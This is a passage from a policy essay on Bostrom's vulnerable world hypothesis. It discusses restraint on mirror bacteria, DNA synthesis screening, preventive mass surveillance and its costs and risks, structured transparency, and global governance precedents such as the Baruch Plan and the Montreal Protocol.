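Scientists have recently tried to give up one invention, the mirror bacterium, long before anyone could make it. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. In natural organisms, DNA is always right-handed and the amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed (Stanford University, 2024). A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024, warned against ever creating one.

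Some of the 38 had spent years working toward the technology. Two of them write in Think Global Health that somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps turn out to be hard. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38, says, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

*The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises the 300-page technical report that accompanied the warning about mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules. According to the report, mirror bacteria would therefore probably resist many of the body's defences, and could spread quickly around the world, kill people and drive vulnerable species of plants and animals to extinction. These claims are uncertain, and the most direct way to test them would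 be to make the organism.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria doubted that countermeasures would be enough. They feared infections that doctors couldn't treat and ecosystem damage that nobody could reverse. Even an effective drug would not protect ecosystems, because nobody could give it to every wild animal or treat whole forests and fields with it, and bacteria living in the soil could keep infecting people. Most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably couldn't infect or eat mirror bacteria. Laboratories could try to contain the bacteria, but containment can fail by accident, and someone could deliberately remove any safeguards built into the organism.

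"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" concluded that mirror organisms "should not be created". It recommended that research with that goal not be permitted and that funders declare they won't support it, unless strong evidence emerges that the organisms would be safe. It did not object to work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Researchers could therefore keep most of the likely commercial benefit.

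Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, notes that the technical report covers both intentional and unintentional routes to disaster. The unintentional route would have been a good example of a Type-0 vulnerability, with well-meaning scientists creating a mirror bacterium because they thought it interesting and harmless. The report's warning makes that much less likely. It does less to prevent intentional misuse, and could even give somebody the idea. Those who issued the warning faced the same problem as Szilard in "easy nukes", since they could hardly persuade other biologists to stop without explaining why. But Szilard's bomb needed only household materials, whereas a malicious reader of the warning is still a long way from being able to make a mirror bacterium, which made it much safer to speak openly.

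*Planetary Protection & Biosafety* describes meetings that scientists responded by planning for 2025, including at the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, to scrutinise the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks. The United States now has a rule that could apply to mirror bacteria. Because it is based on the consequences of research, it can cover them even though they wouldn't appear on a list of existing pathogens. But it has an effect only if officials apply it to mirror bacteria, and only on projects that seek American public money.

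Warnings and conferences cannot bind laboratories. This hardly matters while nobody can do the work, but general progress in synthetic biology will make the work easier. Once many laboratories can do it, one will probably go ahead even if most hold back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Governments probably have at least ten years to turn the scientists' request into law, far more notice than they could expect with most black balls.

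### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis is already a business, and its users do not want to give it up. Laboratories order custom DNA online for vaccines and basic research, and some now make it themselves on benchtop machines. The usual proposal is for suppliers to screen orders by comparing each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening restricts a material that a Type-1 attacker might need while leaving it available to legitimate customers.

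Screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders began as a voluntary practice. Synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 to agree on safeguards, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. In April 2024, the White House required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the period that followed as uncertain.

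The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it a workable system for federally funded science. Certified suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

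The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further doubts from American experts who mostly welcome the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that somebody could divide an order among suppliers so that none of them sees anything suspicious. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that manufacturers don't have to take back older benchtop machines, and that people can obtain dangerous pathogens without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

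Screening also costs suppliers money and delays orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose own company makes DNA, calls the voluntary system "largely an honor system" because a company that skips screening may win the customer. This is a small Type-2b coordination problem, in which ordinary commercial motives weaken a defence against Type-1 attackers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a Senate bill that would solve the problem within the United States by requiring every gene synthesis provider to screen orders. Congress had not passed it or a similar House bill when NTI wrote about them in November 2026.

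Even a law that covered the whole American market would not cover foreign providers. China has about 34 per cent of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and one lax provider can undo the others' care. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty. Companies that sell only in their home market would not have this incentive.

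How much partial coverage helps depends on what happens after a refusal. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent do screen, and each of those has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random gets through 28 per cent of the time. If he can try again elsewhere, his chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 81 per cent. If police stop him after the first refusal, it stays at 28 per cent. The new policy's requirement to report flagged orders to the authorities may therefore be as valuable as better software.

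An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen orders needs only one attempt, so Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers might let an order through. Secrecy can help here, even though it couldn't protect the knowledge of how to make an easy bomb, because the list of lax suppliers changes over time and an attacker can't work it out from physics.

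### Restraint when there is money to lose

The mirror-bacteria warning is good evidence that scientists can spot a danger early and speak up against their own projects, but weak evidence that people would give up something profitable. Almost nobody stood to make money from mirror bacteria within the next decade, and the useful work on mirror molecules could continue. No company had built a factory or promised investors a product, and no government feared that a rival would make them first.

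DNA synthesis suggests how much harder it is to restrain an existing industry. Suppliers were asked only to check their orders, not to stop selling DNA, and many were already doing so. The measure had unusually wide support. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces an open letter from June of that year whose signatories included life scientists, former White House officials and, as ChinaTalk notes, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yet seventeen years after the companies formed their consortium, American law doesn't require most private buyers to use a supplier that screens. A company asked to abandon a nearly finished product would have far more to lose than these suppliers did, and its rivals would have far more to gain by carrying on.

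Governments have sometimes restrained profitable technologies. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which were damaging the ozone layer, even though industry used them worldwide. This is a better precedent than mirror bacteria for restraining a technology with customers and investors. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, and the ban could work despite some cheating, which would not be true of a ban on a technology that let one person kill billions.

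## Preventive policing

If even one violation of a ban is unacceptable, someone has to stop violators in time. Bostrom therefore wants states to be able to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, including people no punishment would deter.

Police have a better chance of preventing an attack if the weapon takes months to prepare rather than an afternoon, and if the preparations look different from ordinary activity. Bostrom finds it plausible that a state making full use of today's technology could already deal with a considerable share of possible Type-1 vulnerabilities.

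Critics sometimes read Bostrom as recommending universal surveillance. A comment on the EA Forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that he calls it necessary only if a certain kind of black ball turns up, such as a germ that could kill billions after a single release. That is a fair account of what he says about particular dangers, but he also says that civilization can't have a general ability to handle Type-1 black balls without watching the whole world in real time.

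Surveillance is less useful against the other types. For Type-2b dangers, fines after the fact are usually enough. Bostrom's exception is the "runaway mob" scenario, in which a growing mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, and the police have to break it up early.

### The High-tech Panopticon

In the eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any prisoner and the prisoners couldn't tell when he was looking. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" extends the idea to everybody. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the ways a government might use the device.

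The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police may arrest the few people who carry on after repeated warnings. People may take off their tags only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

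The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Both software and human supervisors monitor the officers. In a note, Bostrom suggests that the software could instead send an anonymous clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and that the authorities would see it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation.

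He also mentions a version in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This would spare most people, but the list would have to include almost every future attacker. If 8,000 people were willing to attack and the list included 90 per cent of them, 800 would remain unwatched.

### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. At that rate, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about US$1.1 trillion. That is 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about US$88 trillion), slightly more than he claims, but about 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (roughly US$135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates are more appropriate for cameras and computer chips, which cost much the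 same everywhere, and purchasing-power parity for the officers' wages. The difference hardly affects his argument, since a government that expected to save civilization would pay either amount.

It is less clear that US$140 would be enough. Over a year of constant monitoring, it comes to 1.6 cents an hour for the tag, data, analysis and staff. Suppose an officer costs US$10 an hour and needs ten minutes to deal with each alert. The officers would cost US$20 per person per year if the software raised one alert per person per month, but about US$600 if it raised one a day, so the system is affordable only if alerts are rare.

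Bostrom thinks that at US$140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Those savings depend on using it against ordinary crime, but he says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports suppressing only what a very large majority strongly condemns. A government that kept to that limit would lose much of the saving, so it would have a financial reason to ignore the limit.

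### How many attacks it would have to stop

The table shows how many would succeed if all 8,000 people in Bostrom's one-in-a-million estimate could make the weapon and tried to use it.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 80 | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |
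| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% |

The police have to stop more than 99.98 per cent of attempts to bring the expected number of successful ones below one. Even that rate would be far too low if one release of a germ could devastate civilization. Keeping the chance of disaster below 1 per cent would mean missing no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

If weapons are less destructive, preventive policing can fail more often without allowing devastation. If each attack killed 3 million people, it would take 400 successful attacks to cause devastation, so stopping slightly more than 95 per cent of attempts would prevent it. But even if policing stopped 99 per cent, eighty cities would be destroyed.

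Attacks that take several steps are easier to stop. If an attacker has to take four visible steps, and the police have an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one in 99.99 per cent of attempts. In "very easy nukes", where the work takes only an afternoon, the police would have fewer chances to notice an attacker. The chances of detection may also not be independent, because someone who has learned to hide one step from the cameras can probably hide the others.

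### Flagging the innocent

If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the world's people, that would be 8 million people. Even if it also flagged all 8,000 plotters, only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter.

Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed in the "easy nukes" scenario, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people, or 0.01 per cent of the population. Even a frightened public would therefore require software ten times as accurate. If there were only eighty plotters, the same 0.01 per cent error rate would put 10,000 innocent people in jail for each plotter.

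In the Panopticon, a false alarm usually leads to a question, which is much easier to tolerate than jail. But the software assesses people continuously. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of them every day, about three in ten would be questioned by an officer at least once a year. At ten minutes per alert, handling all the alerts worldwide would take roughly 170,000 officers working eight hours a day, which is a manageable number.

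Human review reduces false alarms but also lets some real plots through. If officers dismiss 1 per cent of real plots, 80 of the 8,000 will succeed, however good the software is. Bostrom's panel of citizens seems to do better. If each of the hundred viewers had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising a plot, at least ten would almost certainly vote to investigate it. If each had a 2 per cent chance of misjudging a harmless clip, the authorities would see fewer than one harmless clip in 20,000. However, all the viewers watch the same clip, so a well-disguised plot could fool most of them.

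The viewers would also need to know what a plot looks like. In "easy nukes", the government would have to tell random members of the public to watch for a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Training only the officers would still reveal the secret to well over a hundred thousand people.

### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a specific danger before building such a system, they may not have time to build it. For example, a laboratory might publish a result in *Science*, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, plus the time needed to win political support.

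Bostrom sees two ways support for preventive policing might develop. People might drift into near-total surveillance because each step is useful for something else, such as advertising or preventing child abuse, or a few spectacular attacks might scare governments into building it quickly. But governments would get no such warning if a germ killed billions on its first use.

Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance but not use it fully. He admits this means developing "turnkey totalitarianism", a system a future tyrant would only have to switch on. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous people came to power.

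In reply, Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that a panicked government would otherwise start. He adds that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He gives no figures, but suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a devastating Type-1 danger that appears too suddenly for anyone to build a preventive system in response, and that a system already on standby would prevent the disaster half the time. Building it would lower the chance of devastation by 5 percentage points. If lasting tyranny would be about as bad as devastation, the system would be worth building only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 5 points. The assumed success rate may be optimistic if one missed attack is enough to cause the disaster.

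Keeping the system on standby would also make it less reliable. Engineers need extensive testing to find out whether software misses one plot in a thousand or one in a million, and they can't test it on a weapon that nobody has invented. The cameras could be ready years ahead, but officials would have only those few days to train the software on what to look for.

### What AI has already changed

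The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective conducting surveillance reports where someone went and whom they met, while a detective who is spying also reports what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, and Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, expects an era of mass spying because understanding conversations no longer requires human analysts.

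*intelligence dissolves privacy*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that AI makes it cheaper to record information, process it and draw conclusions from it. Shopkeepers' cameras already film many streets, and software that recognises faces and ways of walking could follow whole crowds from one camera to the next. If a language model can read phone records for a small fraction of what a detective costs, the police might decide to read a hundred times as many. Writing anonymously is also becoming harder. According to a comment on the essay, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, could reliably identify her as the author of unpublished text.

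Some governments already watch people on a large scale. Schneier and Jon Penney's essay *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, about one for every 2.3 people. It describes Lao Duan, whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's system recognised him at an intersection and displayed his face, name and identity number on a billboard that called him untrustworthy. The essay also cites a report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring, including against journalists and protesters.

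In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its model Claude to watch people in the United States. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and search queries. According to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Anthropic lost its contract because of the dispute, which also led to a legal battle over whether the company was a threat to national security. David Bader, a computing professor, says in the article that building profiles of millions of Americans used to take too much computing power but is now trivial.

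American cities are arguing about the same issue on a smaller scale. Many have installed Flock's AI cameras, which read licence plates. After a leak of the company's footage, WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, reported that the cameras also captured details such as pedestrians' clothes, and that one critic called them "Netflix for stalkers". Denver and some other cities have since been dropping Flock. But a commentary reproduced by Schneier on Security (2026) points out that switching to a competitor such as Axon may do little for residents' privacy.

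These developments make Bostrom's cost estimate more believable, but they are weak evidence that the surveillance would be reliable. Software can recognise a debtor at a crossroads much more easily than the first use of a new weapon, because it has a photograph of the debtor. A government can intimidate protesters with software that misses one in five of them, but it might need a miss rate of one in a million to stop a Type-1 attack.

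### Tyranny and conformity

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. A decent government can also set up surveillance that a later government, or the same one in a crisis, abuses. *surveillance and free expression*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that Nazi Germany used census data to find Jews and that the United States used it to find Japanese Americans during the Second World War, uses that few people who answered a census could have expected.

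A system meant to remove one vulnerability could create another. In a note, Bostrom imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today they would risk a revolt and a ruined economy, but with a centralized AI police force and robot workers they might risk neither. Bostrom adds that rulers who were already secure and rich would have less reason to kill anyone. That may be true of self-interested rulers, but the Nazis killed millions for ideological reasons.

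Better control at home might also make wars worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their citizens very effectively. He thinks domestic surveillance might help countries verify arms treaties, but that surveillance could just as plausibly increase the overall danger from Type-2a vulnerabilities.

Schneier and Penney worry most that people who know they are being watched will censor themselves and conform, which would slow social progress. Gay relationships and marijuana, for example, were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Many people came to accept them before they were legalized, partly because others had broken the law and shown that no harm followed. Perfect enforcement would have prevented those violations.

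*intelligence dissolves privacy* offers a partial reply from the same history. Its author, who is gay, thinks gay people won acceptance partly because they became more visible and others discovered how many of them there were and how ordinary they were. But people who come out choose when and whom to tell, often after finding friends in private, and a camera around the neck would take away that choice.

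Bostrom would reply that the hypothesis justifies suppressing only acts that almost everybody condemns, such as mass murder. A government that kept to this limit would have no reason to interfere with anybody's love life. But people would still have to believe that it did so, because fear of being watched is enough to make them conform.

### Choosing whom to prosecute

Almost everybody breaks some law now and then, so authorities with a complete record of everyone's behaviour could pick someone they disliked and search for an offence. Schneier on Security's *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* warns that a government could use such a record to find a real infraction, then prosecute the person or threaten to. The accused might be guilty, which would make the abuse harder to prove.

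One remedy is to change the laws. *intelligence dissolves privacy* gives the example of a road where people routinely drive 20 miles an hour over the posted limit. Tracking every car there would catch nearly all drivers breaking the law, so the author would bring legal standards closer to what people do. This would help with speeding, but revising every law this way would take a long time. A government that valued its power to choose whom to prosecute might also not want to do it.

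A simpler remedy is to make the recordings inadmissible in court except in cases of mass destruction. But officials could still use them for blackmail, and the public would want exceptions as soon as a recording showed a murder. The restriction would also give up the savings from reducing ordinary crime, which Bostrom counts as a benefit of the system.

### The Ye Wenjie effect

Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is supposed to stop. Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group of people, and asks what turns somebody into a member. He takes his answer from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death. Later, at a secret military radio station, she receives a message from another planet warning humanity to stay silent. By then she despises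 humanity, so she answers and invites the aliens to invade.

The "Ye Wenjie effect" is Ćirković's hypothesis that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He fears a vicious circle in which increased surveillance gradually makes a society more totalitarian, its oppression creates more people who want to destroy the world, and the government responds with still more surveillance. He wants to break the circle by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people. He suspects opponents of tyranny may be easier to win back because they have kept some moral sense.

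His main evidence is a novel, supported by political theorists who described a fascination with death in totalitarian movements. The novel also contains a counterexample, since Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by deep ecology. Aum Shinrikyo is another, since it recruited its members in democratic Japan. Still, oppression can matter without explaining every attacker. Ye is a worrying example because the government that ruined her life also gave her the transmitter. Ordinary citizens of an oppressive state may hate it just as much, but its scientists and officers have better access to weapons.

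If oppressive policing creates more attackers, the harm depends on how well the surveillance works. If the police stop half of all attacks but their methods double the number of attackers, the expected number of successful attacks does not change. If they stop 99.98 per cent, oppression would have to multiply the attackers by 5,000 to cancel the benefit. A partly built system is therefore the most likely to backfire, and any system would take years to complete.

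Under Bostrom's log-uniform prior, the same reasoning that made halving the residual look so unhelpful implies that doubling it would raise the probability of devastation by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Those who think deradicalization achieves too little to be worthwhile should therefore not worry much about a doubling either. Ćirković himself accepts that something like the Panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky.

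### Structured transparency

Bostrom's proposed safeguard is structured transparency, which means arranging a system so that people learn only what they need for an approved purpose. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without a guard having to open it and see everything inside.

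They identify three obstacles. People who receive information can usually copy it and use it for something else. Useful facts often come bundled with private ones, as when a video that shows where a suspect was also shows everyone nearby. And an overseer who checks for misuse has to see the data, so someone else has to check that the overseer doesn't misuse it.

They also list five things that such a system may need to provide. Applied to the freedom tag, they would be:

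- Input privacy: the computers can analyse the video without anyone at the data centre being able to watch it.
- Output privacy: an officer who receives an alert can't work out unrelated facts about the wearer.
- Input verification: the officer can confirm that the video really came from that tag.
- Output verification: inspectors can confirm that the software ran the approved test and no other.
- Flow governance: nobody can change the rules without the consent of the other parties.

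Engineers have built some of the parts. Millions of people use end-to-end encryption, which lets a company deliver messages it can't read. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation allows several computers to produce a joint result without showing one another their data. But Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use, and that homomorphic encryption required a lot of computation even for fairly simple tasks. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) lists the same tools and says many could *theoretically* carry out any calculation. Analysing billions of live videos this way for 1.6 cents an hour each is far beyond what these tools can do now. It would be more practical for the tag to analyse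 its own video and transmit only alerts.

Bostrom also wants the system to need permission from several independent parties before it can operate. Cryptographers can already enforce this mathematically by dividing a key among the parties. Suppose five institutions each hold a share, and a would-be tyrant has an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each one. If all five must agree, the tyrant's chance of controlling the system is one in 100,000. But if each honest institution has a 1 per cent chance of failing to respond in an emergency, the system will fail to start about 5 per cent of the time, which is far too often to stop a Type-1 attack. If any three are enough, the system will almost always start, but the tyrant's chance rises to about one in 117. The chances are also not independent in practice, since a political party that wins one election may appoint the heads of all five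 institutions.

Secrecy makes output verification especially difficult. Inspectors can't confirm that the software is running the approved test unless they know what the test looks for, which in the "easy nukes" scenario is the recipe for the bomb. A government could tell only a small panel of inspectors, but everyone else would have to trust the panel that the software wasn't also looking for protest leaflets.

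## Global governance

Preventive policing protects people only from those their own government wants to stop. In the "safe first strike" scenario, the government itself is the danger. A president who could monitor everyone in the country would still fear a surprise attack from abroad and be tempted to launch first.

Policing at home also fails to solve most Type-2b problems, in which many people each do a little harm. Bostrom points out that a state might be able to enforce any environmental law perfectly and still not pass one. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and prevents $500 of damage worldwide, of which 2 per cent would have fallen on that country. It pays $50 for a benefit of $10, so it does better by leaving the cuts to others. If every country reasons this way, they all end up worse off than if they had all made the cuts.

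A Type-1 danger can also require states to cooperate. Bostrom imagines a germ that could kill billions after a single malicious use, and says it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without safeguards. He compares a state that refuses them, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the first state is otherwise well governed. If one person in a million is willing to attack, a country of 8 million people without safeguards has eight potential attackers. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of being able to attack and succeeding, the chance of disaster is about 34 per cent, even if every other country prevents all attacks. Attackers from elsewhere could also move to the country without safeguards.

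| Vulnerability | Policing within states | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, all states willing to police | Needed | May not be needed |
| Type-1, some states unwilling | Needed | Needed |
| Type-2a | Little help, and may make wars worse | Needed |
| Type-2b | Ordinary law enforcement is usually enough | Needed if states leave the effort to others |
| Type-0 | Little help | May stop others from rushing ahead |

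States may be easier to persuade in the Type-1 case than in the climate case. The last state has a strong reason to police if all the others do so perfectly, because its own residents are then the only remaining threat to it. But if twenty states don't police, none gains much by starting alone. A treaty could help them start together, provided they agree that the danger is real.

### A narrow power, but a strong one

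Bostrom's argument supports global governance only for settling disputes between states where failure would devastate civilization. Such governance has to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate races to develop possible black balls, and manage the worst problems of shared resources.

Global governance does not have to mean a world government. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency, though he is not recommending conquest. But rivals who saw a superpower becoming dominant might attack while they still could, so an attempt to prevent a Type-2a disaster could cause one.

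Any institution that does this job must be able to overrule a nuclear power on a matter of national survival, so it needs great power even though its remit is narrow. For the "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom suggests dismantling all nuclear weapons, or letting the global institution keep some in case anyone rebuilds theirs. If the institution kept some, whoever commanded them could destroy any country without fear of retaliation.

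Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to set up global governance after a danger appears, because negotiations can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. If nine countries must all consent and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing at a given moment, the chance that all nine are willing is only 39 per cent. A more frightening weapon might make countries more willing to agree, but it might also increase what a country could gain by cheating.

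### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to build a similar institution in 1946. In January, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. In March, an American report named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended international control. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so it could work only if the Soviet Union cooperated.

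The version that the United States proposed in June was mostly the work of Bernard Baruch, a financier. He added penalties for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. The Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections, while the United States promised to give up its bombs later. Soviet leaders feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, and in December they declined to endorse it. Talks continued without success until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

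Moving first was risky for both sides. If the United States disarmed first, it would lose its advantage before it knew whether inspections worked. If the Soviet Union opened its factories first, it would reveal their locations to a nuclear-armed rival in exchange for only a promise. The veto raised a similar problem. A country that could veto its own punishment had little to fear from cheating, but a country without a veto had to trust a council in which its rivals had more allies.

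Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may back a plan because it expects the other side to refuse.

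One failure doesn't prove that such plans are hopeless, since this one came as the Cold War was beginning and only one side had the bomb. Two equally matched powers might find it easier to give something up at the same time. But they would still be negotiating during an arms race, and waiting for equality means letting the weaker side catch up.

### Disarmament and the ozone layer

*The Baruch Plan*, a study published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came out a quarter of a century after the plan failed, while American diplomats were preparing for a second round of talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Those talks and later ones brought some agreements, but Bostrom considers the results limited. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, and he thinks that getting rid of all or most of their weapons would have reduced it substantially and saved them more than ten trillion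 dollars. Even an 80 per cent cut from the peak of 70,000 warheads would leave 14,000.

The last cuts to nuclear arsenals are the hardest to agree on. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each and one secretly keeps an extra 50, it gains an advantage of 1 per cent. If both have promised to keep none, the same 50 warheads give it a monopoly. Inspections therefore have to be more accurate as arsenals shrink, and a government that doubts their accuracy will want to stop disarming while it can still retaliate.

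The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, went much better. Manufacturers had substitutes, which lowered the cost of complying. In the emissions example above, a country would make the cuts without any treaty if they cost it less than $10 a tonne. Governments could also give up the chemicals without becoming more vulnerable to invasion. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer countries later helped poorer ones pay for the change.

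Violations of the ban on chlorofluorocarbons were also easier to detect and less dangerous than secret work on a doomsday pathogen would be. Scientists can measure chlorofluorocarbons in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of illegal production, but the same delay in detecting work on such a pathogen could be fatal.

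The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for Type-2b dangers when the technologies that cause them have cheap substitutes, but a poor one for "safe first strike", because a frightened government has no substitute for the weapon.

### Hanson on competition and decay

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Bostrom in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a November 2018 post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, while the paper was circulating before publication. He thinks it's fair to look for neglected benefits of stronger governance, but only if people look equally hard for neglected harms. He also distrusts policy based on extreme cases, because some unlikely catastrophes may justify more government and others less, and they are very hard to weigh against each other.

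Hanson was also sceptical that small groups were becoming more dangerous, because he had seen no data series showing it. He cited Anders Sandberg's finding that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. This is a good reply to claims of a steady trend, but the hypothesis requires only one sufficiently bad future invention.

Hanson thinks decay is a neglected harm of world government. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he observes that large software systems, legal codes, companies and empires tend to become more tangled and less adaptable as they age. Industries and ecosystems keep improving because new members replace old ones, but a world government would have nothing to replace it. Hanson suspects that something similar is already happening informally, as officials everywhere copy one another's policies on medicine, finance and schools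 and hesitate to be different.

A bad world government could also last longer because it would have no outside rivals. Econlib (2005) argues that a totalitarian state survives only if each generation of leaders chooses loyal successors. While free countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn from them, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall behind. A world government would not face this dilemma. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that it would probably have to suppress some of the world's diversity, since there would be little point in creating it if every country could keep its own policies.

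If ten independent governments each have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. A single world government with the same risk would have a 10 per cent chance of leaving no free country anywhere. The expected share of humanity living under tyranny is the same in both cases, but with ten governments people would almost certainly have somewhere to flee to and a better example to copy.

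The comparison reverses for a weapon that lets any one government devastate the world. If each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. Having many governments protects people from a universal tyranny but increases the number of governments that could use such a weapon. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom is about which of these dangers is more likely.

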